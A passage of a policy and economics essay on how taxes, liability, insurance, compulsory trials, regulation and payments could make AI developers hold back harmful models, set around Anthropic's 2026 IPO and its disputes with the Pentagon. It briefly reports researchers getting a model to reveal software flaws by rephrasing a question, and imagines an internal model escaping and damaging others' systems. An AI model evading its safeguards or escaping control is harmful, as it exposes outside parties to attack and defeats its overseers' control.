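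Investors gave financial reasons for buying or avoiding the shares. In The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), one strategist warned against overpaying, and an analyst thought some buyers were afraid of missing out. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Any such discount was probably small compared with investors' other disagreements. Morningstar thought a share was worth $92, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

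The amount raised is more informative than the price. Investors put over $107 billion into Anthropic, which says it will slow down when necessary and whose founders they can't outvote, so a public commitment to caution doesn't prevent a developer from raising money. Some investors, such as Google and Nvidia, would have had reason to invest anyway because they profit when Anthropic buys more computing.

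### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures later that month, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them publicly and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

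The government's conduct had undermined its case. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here".

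The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the second designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would build in refusals the contract didn't allow. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may still use the model.

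Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that a law aimed at hostile foreigners would now reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The Washington court's reasoning means that a safeguard built into a model can count against the company that sells it. The San Francisco ruling protects a developer that explains its refusal in public, but it still lets the Pentagon buy from another company.

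Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Their agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $33.24 billion the company took in during the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has disclosed that government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue. It also says the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business. If so, most of the loss must be business from private customers or contracts it had only hoped to win. A small firm that sold mainly to the military could hardly have refused.

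### The restrictions of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 went on public sale, the Commerce Department banned foreign users, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, relays media reports that the complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal software flaws by rephrasing a question, and the company took the finding to the White House. Some analysts doubted Amazon's motives because it also sells rival models.

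Anthropic called the flaws minor and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model built to write secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, said that taking the models away hurt defenders as well as attackers, and objected that the government had decided in secret.

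Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Altman told employees he hoped to release GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks later.

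### Whether caution bought better treatment

Anthropic's handling of Mythos seemed to repair some of the damage from February. The company briefed senior officials before it let any outsider use the model, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials, according to the San Francisco court's order. The National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports from around that time, seven weeks after the president had told every agency to drop Anthropic.

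Officials wanted Mythos because it was good at finding security flaws, and they would have wanted it just as much if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. Any goodwill the company earned did not prevent the export order eight weeks later. Hegseth responded by boasting that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

OpenAI got a private request before launch, while Anthropic got an order after customers had started using its model. OpenAI's early cooperation may explain the gentler treatment. The timing may also explain it, because officials can simply ask a company to hold back a model that customers don't have yet. OpenAI also had better relations with the administration and had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

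The Pentagon deals are also hard to interpret. If OpenAI's red lines were as strict as Anthropic's, the government was willing to accept caution and had punished Anthropic for something else, such as arguing in public. If they were weaker, OpenAI got better treatment by being less cautious. Amodei took the second view in a leaked memo, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but as Anthropic's chief executive he was not neutral.

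The GPT-5.6 request suggests a less obvious benefit of restraint. Officials took a standard of danger from Anthropic's April warning about Mythos, and by June they were applying it to a competitor. If the government holds back every model with a given ability, the first developer to stop loses less, because its American rivals, though not its foreign ones, have to stop too. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that sudden shutdowns could push foreign customers towards home-grown models, which China already has.

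## Taxes, liability and testing rules that make harmful releases costlier

Customers and investors have given developers little clear reward for protecting strangers, so a government that wants more restraint may have to make harmful releases more expensive. It can tax a release in advance, make developers pay damages afterwards, require insurance or fine companies that break safety rules. When these measures work, developers bear a larger share of the harm they cause. A government can also require a small trial before a wide release, which helps most when nobody knows how large the harm will be.

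### Charging before or after the harm

In the first section's example, a developer released a harmful model because its profit of 100 exceeded the 50 it had to pay towards 250 of harm. A tax of 200 on the release would bring its bill to 250 and make it hold the model back. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920. Courts would have the same effect if they reliably made the developer pay for all the damage.

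An official setting the tax has to estimate the harm before it happens, whereas a court can measure it afterward. Liability therefore leaves the forecasting to the developer, who usually knows the model best. But damages deter a developer only if it foresees the harm and expects that victims could trace it to the company.

People disagree about whether a developer should pay when a criminal misuses its model. *Liability for misuse of models* discusses a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, who points out that people defrauded over the telephone can't sue the phone company. He would let developers earn protection from lawsuits over misuse, but they would stay liable for their own use of a model, for example if an internal model escaped and damaged other people's systems. The analogy is imperfect, because a phone company doesn't listen to calls, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already screen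 requests for hacking. If the protection depended on good screening, developers would still have a reason to screen.

Companies also limit their liability by contract, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that firms selling legal help from AI often do this. These terms bind the customers who accept them, but not other people whom the product harms.

### When damages exceed what the company can pay

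Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion can earn $100 million by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion accident. The expected harm is $500 million. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so it expects to pay only $10 million, or 2% of the expected harm. It releases the model and gains $90 million on average, even if the courts award every victim full damages.

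The company also has too little reason to make the model safer. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would save outsiders $250 million on average, but the company only $5 million. Doubling the damages wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay those either.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that companies disregard any liability beyond their assets, and finds the problem acute among young firms with little money. The largest AI developers are no longer in that position. Anthropic, for example, could pay for a $50 billion accident out of its cash and short-term investments, so liability can deter it from disasters that would bankrupt a start-up many times over. But a company able to pay $200 billion would still bear only 20% of a $1 trillion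 catastrophe.

### Insurance as a condition of release

If the law required the company in the example to insure itself for the full $50 billion, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $500 million. That is more than the $100 million profit, so the company would hold the model back. Bankruptcy would let it escape the damages, but it would have to pay the premium before anything went wrong.

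*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that such insurance has to be compulsory, because a company gains nothing by insuring against claims it could never pay. It cites evidence from environmental law, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling in Texas. Boomhower found that an insurance requirement substantially improved small drillers' environmental record and reduced their output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

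The compulsory cover has to be large enough to deter the release. If it were only $5 billion, the premium would be about $50 million and the company would release the model. The insurer must also be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. If both pay the same premium, insurance can make matters worse, because the insurer pays for accidents that would have cost the developer its own money.

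Insurers have little experience of large AI accidents to base prices on, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point to efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a jointly owned non-profit company, as American nuclear operators do. Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, who would lose their capital in a disaster. If losses would still bankrupt the company responsible, the paper suggests making the rest of the industry pay the remainder.

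When developers share the cost of the damage they cause, each has more reason to monitor the others' safety but less reason to attend to its own. If five members split every loss equally, each pays for only a fifth of the damage it causes, unless the group inspects its members and charges the riskier ones more.

### Why developers skip trials that society wants

Guerreiro and colleagues compare taxes and liability with compulsory testing. In their model, a developer can sell its product to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. The trial may reveal how much harm the product does to people who don't use it, and the developer can then expand the release or withdraw the product. The developer bears only part of that harm and expects less of it than the regulator does.

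Suppose a product is worth $10 to each of a million people, and they would all pay that much for it. There is a 50% chance that it harms nobody and a 50% chance that each user causes $30 of harm to others. Selling it to everyone would cost society $5 million on average. A trial on 10,000 people would cost society $50,000 on average, but if it revealed whether the product was harmful, it would also give society a 50% chance of gaining $10 million from a safe release, so the trial is clearly worthwhile. But a developer that pays for only 20% of the harm expects to pay $3 in damages for each $10 sale, so it skips the trial and sells to everyone immediately.

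Forcing the developer to run the trial doesn't solve the problem. The table shows what happens if the trial reveals $30 of harm per user.

| Rule after the trial | What the developer expects to pay per user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides, at a 20% share | $6 | Release |
| Full liability | $30 | Held back |
| Full liability, but the company can pay only $8 per user | $8 | Release |
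| Full liability, but the developer still believes the harm is $9 | $9 | Release |
| The regulator decides | Not relevant | Held back |

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a compulsory trial followed by a regulator's decision gives the best outcome in their model, even when companies can't pay for all the damage. An ordinary tax per user does worse because developers with different beliefs respond differently to the same rate. In theory, the regulator could tax optimistic developers at a higher rate, but then every developer would pretend to be pessimistic.

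In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) favoured combining trials with liability. This came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even if developers had limited liability. The 2026 version replaces liability with approval because a developer that underestimates the harm will also underestimate the damages it would owe.

Developers that do run trials make them too big, because most of the harm during a trial falls on other people. Suppose a trial with a quarter as many users has half the chance of producing an answer. In the model, a developer that sees three times as much benefit per dollar of cost as society does will choose a trial nine times as large. The regulator therefore has to require the trial and cap the number of users.

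The strongest assumption Guerreiro and colleagues make is that the regulator's beliefs are correct. They measure society's gains by those beliefs, so the regulator's errors don't reduce the gains they measure. Trials also miss rare harms. If one user in a million would do something catastrophic with a product, a trial on 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including one. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a developer's voluntary trial, but testing with carefully selected partners could reveal little about how criminals would use the model.

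### Whether waiting teaches anything

A trial is useful only if people learn about harm by using the product. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes instead that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely. In the model, many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

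One illustration of the model assumes a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the danger takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the industries using the technology then get stuck with it. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one improves by 3.8% instead, it takes almost 60 years.

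In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of its benefits in the distant future, so society loses relatively little by delaying it a few years.

Companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman derive the yearly tax that would correct this:

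tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q ÷ (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a danger appears if there is one, and η is the chance of getting stuck. Yearly damage is δ times the industry's output, Q, and companies pay for γQ of it. Dividing by the interest rate, ρ, minus the technology's growth rate, g, converts the yearly losses into a single sum.

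In an industry where the damage would be four times output and companies would pay for half of it, the tax under the slower growth rate starts at 71% of output (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.014). After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8% and the tax to 30%. The government would need a separate rate for each industry, which requires far more information than it is likely to have. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it could instead ban the most dangerous uses of the technology until a set date and allow the rest.

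The 40-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that both technologies start out equally good. Under that assumption, no industry should switch for about the first 18 years, and by then the new technology is still only 11% better. If it were 50% better from the start, then under the same formula about 12% of industries should switch immediately and all of them within roughly 30 years. The model supports caution about irreversible uses, but it is a poor guide to how long to wait.

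Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm shows up only when people use the technology. Suppose using it brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does 3 of harm in each, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it also reveals whether the harm is real. There is a 60% chance that it isn't, and people can then safely keep using the technology, which adds 0.54 on average (0.6 × 0.9). The total gain is 0.34, so society should adopt the technology at once and drop it if harm appears.

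If nobody can reverse the adoption, the second period also brings a loss on average. Full adoption then loses 0.38 in total, and the best choice is not to adopt the technology at all. At a 30% chance of harm, society should adopt it fully if it can reverse course, but only about 59% of the way if it can't.

ElevenLabs could restrict its voice-cloning service once abuse appeared, much as Gans would recommend, but Microsoft's researchers couldn't recall copies of their downloadable speech model. Even when a developer can withdraw a model, waiting for harm to reveal a danger is a bad approach if that harm could be catastrophic.

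In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argues for more small-scale experiments rather than a pause. This is close to the compulsory trial that Guerreiro and colleagues want, so they disagree less in practice than the theory suggests. They disagree more about what should follow the trial. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that liability often does better than restrictions imposed in advance, partly because a restriction can stop a technology from improving enough for its benefits to outweigh its harm. But his model assumes that everyone agrees on the chance of harm, and liability loses much of its advantage when developers are more optimistic than regulators.

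### Who should look for the harm

A company can investigate its product's dangers before release, but doing so takes people and money away from developing the product. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) concludes that the main responsibility for investigating belongs to whichever side, company or regulator, can do it more cheaply. It recommends that regulators take the lead in aerospace, where they have established ways to assess harm and diverting engineers would be costly, and that companies take the lead on digital platforms, which regulators find hard to assess.

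Even well-designed fines can stop companies from checking whether their products do harm. Suppose a product earns 100 and a regulator will fine its maker 60 if anyone proves that it does harm. Without proof, the product stays on sale. If the regulator has a 50% chance of finding proof, a company that doesn't investigate expects a fine of 30. If the company found and published the proof itself, it would pay the full 60.

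Now suppose the regulator bans any product whose harm remains unknown. A company that doesn't investigate earns 20 on average, because half the time the regulator finds the proof and leaves it with 40, and the other half it earns nothing. If the company publishes the evidence itself, it keeps 40 for certain, so it has a reason to investigate. But if the fine took the whole 100, the company would earn nothing either way and would have no reason to investigate.

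To get companies to investigate, a government may have to let the regulator ban some products without proof, or limit fines for very harmful ones, even where that leads to worse decisions about the products. Bans without proof have a mixed record. Figueroa and colleagues credit them with keeping thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, off the American market, but think the United States was wrong to ban cyclamate, an artificial sweetener that other countries allowed with little evidence of harm.

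Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that the regulator can investigate a product only after it goes on sale, but the UK's AI Security Institute has tested some AI systems before release. It also assumes that companies can't easily change a product once they discover the harm, but AI developers can often retrain a system or add a filter.

### Why model providers may spend less on safety than their customers

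Most people use AI through products that other companies build on a developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies using a chatbot. The agencies pay for the chatbot's mistakes, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider doesn't pay directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

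Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $4 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. The total saving of $10 million makes the training worth doing. But each agency negotiates its own price, and if the provider can recover only 30% of the savings through higher fees, it gets $3 million and doesn't do the training. An agency that pays for its own safety training keeps all the savings and gains an edge over its rivals. Tsoy finds that this competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

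In the model, a provider also invests more in safety if customers pay a subscription than if they pay per token. Anthropic earns most of its money from customers who pay by usage.

Minimum safety standards for the provider or its customers never reduce total safety investment in the model, and fines for accidents increase it. But if the rules are too strict, the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data would reduce. The main welfare measure also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The model therefore helps explain why a provider might tolerate a rude or careless chatbot, but it can't show whether the market would stop a company from releasing an AI system that helps people break into hospitals.

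### What the law did by the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

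The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' sales. Suppose a company with annual sales of $50 billion could earn $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. With a 30% chance of the maximum fine, it would expect to pay $450 million, leaving an expected gain of $550 million. The fine applies only to companies that break the rules, so a developer that follows them owes nothing under the Act even if it does enormous damage. Losing access to European customers for several months would be a greater threat to most developers than the fine.

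Guerreiro and colleagues say the system they recommend is close to the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision. But the results of the economic model depend on compulsory testing and approval before release. Under the Act, companies choose whether to join a sandbox, and developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a general-purpose model.

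Europe is also making it easier to sue. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone who suffers injury, property damage or data loss because of a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

American states impose much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

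No developer is known to have delayed a release because of the AI Act's fines or SB 53. This is weak evidence that the laws have no effect, because companies don't always give their legal reasons and the Commission had held its powers for only four months by early December. Older laws have delayed products. Google postponed Bard's launch in the European Union until July 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information, and Meta put off its European AI assistant in 2024 at the same regulator's request. Both cases concerned personal data. The biometric laws that kept some products out of Illinois and Texas also protect something specific, such as a face or a voice, and violations are easier to prove when a court can identify what the law protects.

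### The cost to useful products

Rules that make harmful releases costlier can also stop good ones, as in the first section's example of a developer that pays for all the harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that relying on liability alone can make companies too cautious, especially with new technologies. Regulators can be too cautious as well. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, the regulator protects consumers and ignores profits, so it bans some products whose total benefits exceed their harm.

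The best evidence that this happens comes from medical implants. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would extend to large suppliers of the plastics used in them. These suppliers earned little from the sales and could lose a lot in court, so some stopped supplying implant makers. Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers in 1998.

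AI has a similar supply chain. A developer that feared lawsuits over medical advice might ban all medical uses of its model, which would also stop a hospital from using it to build a carefully supervised tool. The analogy is limited because implants were a tiny market for the plastics makers, whereas AI developers depend on selling their models. Patents are also an imperfect measure of what patients lost, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous.

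Delays do less harm when people have an alternative. Europeans waited about four months longer than Americans for Bard, but most of them could use ChatGPT in the meantime. Rules can also limit the harm from delays by exempting low-risk products. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator steps in only when the expected harm to outsiders is large compared with the product's value. SB 53 instead applies its main requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares start-ups the paperwork, although they are the companies least able to pay for an accident.

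## Paying developers not to release

Taxes, liability and testing rules need a government willing to impose costs on a powerful industry. A government could instead pay a developer to hold a model back, much as some countries pay landowners to leave forests standing. Governments and foundations already fund AI safety research, and campaigners have proposed tax credits and preference in government contracts. But no known scheme pays developers to keep a finished model off the market.

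### What a payment could buy

In the first section's example, the developer gains 50 by releasing its model and everyone else loses a net 140, because users gain 60 while the people harmed lose 200. The developer should accept anything above 50 to hold the model back, and everyone else should be willing to pay anything below 140. At a price of 95, each side would be 45 better off than if the model were released.

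The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle such conflicts by bargaining if bargaining is easy. Here it would be very hard, because millions of people may be at risk, most of them don't know it, and each would rather let the others pay. A government is the obvious buyer because it can collect money from everybody, though users would still lose their 60 unless it compensated them too.

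A rival may also release a similar model, with probability q. If the rival's model would bring users the same benefits and do outsiders the same harm, the developer's restraint has an expected value of 140(1 − q) to everyone else.

| Chance that a rival fills the gap (q) | Value of restraint to everyone else | Left over after paying the developer 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 90 |
| 30% | 98 | 48 |
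| 60% | 56 | 6 |
| About 64% | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 28 | Less than nothing |

Once q passes about 64%, no payment suits both sides. This calculation excludes the rival's own profit, which the people paying would not receive. A deal could still work at a higher q if the rival's model were less harmful or came out much later, or if the developer expected to share the market with the rival and so would give up less than 50.

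The government could also try to pay the rival not to release. Paying both developers would cost at least 100, which is still less than 140. A third developer would raise the total to 150 if each could earn 50 as the only one to release. The last developer to sign could also demand far more than 50, since the other deals are worthless unless it signs.

Real payments would be large. If a delay cut Anthropic's sales by a tenth for one month, the company would lose about $480 million, based on its third-quarter revenue and usual 85% margin.

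### What existing and proposed rewards pay for

| Reward | Status for AI in late 2026 | What earns the money |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | In use | Safety research |
| Prizes | In use | Finding or fixing flaws |
| US research tax credit | In use | Research of almost any kind |
| Safety research tax credit | Proposed | Spending more on safety than last year |
| Usage credit | Proposed | Buying a certified model |
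| Preference in federal contracts | Proposed | Leadership in safety |
| Buyout of a dangerous model | No known offer | Not releasing it |

Most grants go to researchers outside the big companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. One early grant came closer to paying a developer for caution. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and one of its leaders joined OpenAI's board. The foundation hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety but didn't require it to hold anything back. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 two years later, but it is unclear whether the grant affected that decision.

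Prizes suit achievements that judges can inspect. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded $8.5 million to the three winners of a contest to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws. A developer that holds back a model has no comparable achievement to show judges.

American companies can already claim a tax credit for research, whether it makes a model safer or more powerful. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a credit for safety alone. Under ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a company would get back 25% of its spending on security research and responsible development. To qualify, it would have to spend more than the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. ARI began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget bill (Axios, 2025), but the bill became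 law in July without it.

ARI included the condition about last year's spending so that companies couldn't collect money for what they already do, but the condition would work poorly in an industry growing this fast. A company that spent $100 million last year, and would have spent $150 million this year anyway, meets the condition without changing its plans. It would receive $37.5 million if the credit covered all its spending, or $12.5 million if the credit covered only the increase, and it could keep the money even if it then released a dangerous model.

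Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, propose a similar credit but would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. A company with large credits would then risk losing them if it made a bad release.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that such rewards are easier to pass than mandates while American politicians see AI as a race with China. He cites the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. The companies already had plenty of money, he says, but the credit changed where they spent additional money. He thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, since OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team but gave it 1% to 2%. However, the Orphan Drug Act also protected each new drug from competition for seven years, so the tax credit was only part of the incentive.

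A developer might also relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel replies that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense. But Arbel underestimates how easy relabelling is, because a company needs no elaborate scheme to present its existing research plans as safety research.

His proposed usage credit could have more effect on releases. Customers who bought a certified model would get back part of the price, perhaps 10%. Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month and certification would delay it by a month. The credit might let the developer charge 10% more after the release, adding $50 million a month. If customers bought nothing during the delay, the developer would lose $425 million in profit and need eight and a half months to recover it. That is too long for a company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models less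 than six months old. But if four fifths of the customers bought the previous model instead, the developer would lose $85 million and recover it in under two months. The credit could therefore pay for a short delay to finish testing, but the developer would get nothing from it for a model that never passed.

Arbel also wants safety leaders to get priority for federal contracts. Government work brought Anthropic at most $37 million a month in the first nine months of 2026, and doubling that would cover very little of a $480 million loss. So far the American government has mostly used its buying power to penalize restraint, as it did when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September promised audits and internal controls voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*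 (2026), and the government announced no payment in return. Meanwhile, two members of Congress have proposed a tax credit of up to $2,500 per employee for teaching staff to use AI, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits*.

Medals are cheaper. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, and points to a federal scheme that honours safe workplaces. The scheme's members have about half the injuries usual in their industries, but workplaces need a good record to join, so many were probably safer before they were honoured.

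Governments have occasionally bought inventions outright, but usually to spread them, as France did with an early form of photography in 1839. In 2007, by contrast, Ecuador asked other countries for $3.6 billion to leave a large oil field under the Yasuní national park untouched. It abandoned the plan in 2013, after receiving about $13 million.

A private buyer might have worse motives. Drug companies have paid the makers of cheap generic copies to stay off the market. In 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that these deals were costing consumers $3.5 billion a year. If a competitor offered to pay for an AI model to stay unreleased, the public would have good reason to ask whether the payment was for safety at all.

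### Giving away part of the winner's profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate part of any enormous profits they make later. Each year, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, it would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

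In the paper's main example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion and gives away $488 billion, just under 10%. The money would go to the public, for purposes such as retraining people whose jobs AI has taken, so a developer that held back a system would get none of it.

The clause could still make developers less reckless by making victory less valuable. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which e is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to a rival. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d the fraction of its value that a team considers lost when the money goes to good causes instead. The teams then behave as if their enmity were

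e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd).

With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and public knowledge of everyone's capability, the chance of disaster in the earlier table was 67%. If d is 0.2 and the winner gives away 56% of the prize, enmity falls by half and the chance of disaster drops to 42%. Each team's average payoff more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.39, because disasters, which leave the winner with nothing, become less likely. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to back out after learning how strong their rivals are.

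The brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested are much too low for this. Under the same formula, a rate of just under 10% cuts the chance of disaster only from 67% to 64%. The result also depends on d. If shareholders see no value in the donations, d is 1 and the clause leaves enmity unchanged, however much the winner gives away.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind the winner only if every competitor has signed, so that no company has to fear being the only one to give money away. But a single refusal would then cancel the whole arrangement. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a signatory would use accounting tricks or break its promise, and a company earning trillions would be hard to sue. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI once had a similar rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but dropped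 it when it restructured in 2025.

Developers could instead own shares in each other. Suppose a developer owns 20% of a rival and loses 50 by holding back a model, and the rival gains that 50 by releasing its own. The developer gets 10 back through its shares, but only if the rival releases, in which case holding back has done the public no good. Shares in a rival are therefore better at discouraging developers from cutting corners than at keeping a harmful model off the market.

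### When rewards beat punishments

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a race in which competitors reward or punish one another. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost each round. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves faster, at speed s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The first team to finish takes a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. Teams meet in pairs, over and over, and tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. They have four to choose from:

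- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Safe and punishing: the team slows down a rival that has just been unsafe, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, and loses some speed itself.
- Safe and rewarding: the team speeds up a rival that has just been safe, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, and again loses some speed.

Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize with probability 1 − p. Being safe is therefore better for the pair when s(1 − p) is below 1. But an unsafe team also beats a safe one and takes the whole prize. Once teams count that advantage, they move towards safety only when 3s(1 − p) is below 1. If unsafe teams are 50% faster (s = 1.5), the model has three ranges:

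| Chance of disaster (p) | Better for both teams | What most teams do without incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Incentives can help only in the middle range. Punishment works there even if the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. A reward works only if the rival gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, if a team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, rewarding teams can match unsafe ones once p passes 44% instead of 78%. Rewards beat punishments when the giver loses a lot of speed and the rival gains much more. Otherwise punishments do at least as well.

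Few teams keep giving rewards for long, because a safe team does better by accepting rewards and giving none. The teams that give rewards still matter, because they displace unsafe teams before being displaced themselves by safe teams that don't give rewards.

Strong punishment backfires when p is low, because it stops teams from taking risks that would have left both better off. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishments when the risk is clearly high.

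That advice suits AI less well than it seems to, because in the model a disaster hurts only the team that causes it. At p = 30%, two unsafe teams earn 1.05 for every 1 that two safe teams earn. If each disaster also cost outsiders half the value of the prize, the total after subtracting that loss would be about 0.83, and punishing the unsafe teams would be right. Outside the model, a reward could also backfire by speeding up a team that was only pretending to be careful.

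Unlike Han and colleagues' rewards, which speed up careful developers, a payment for holding back slows them down. If only careful developers accept the money, a careless one may take the lead.

### Whether the payment changed anything

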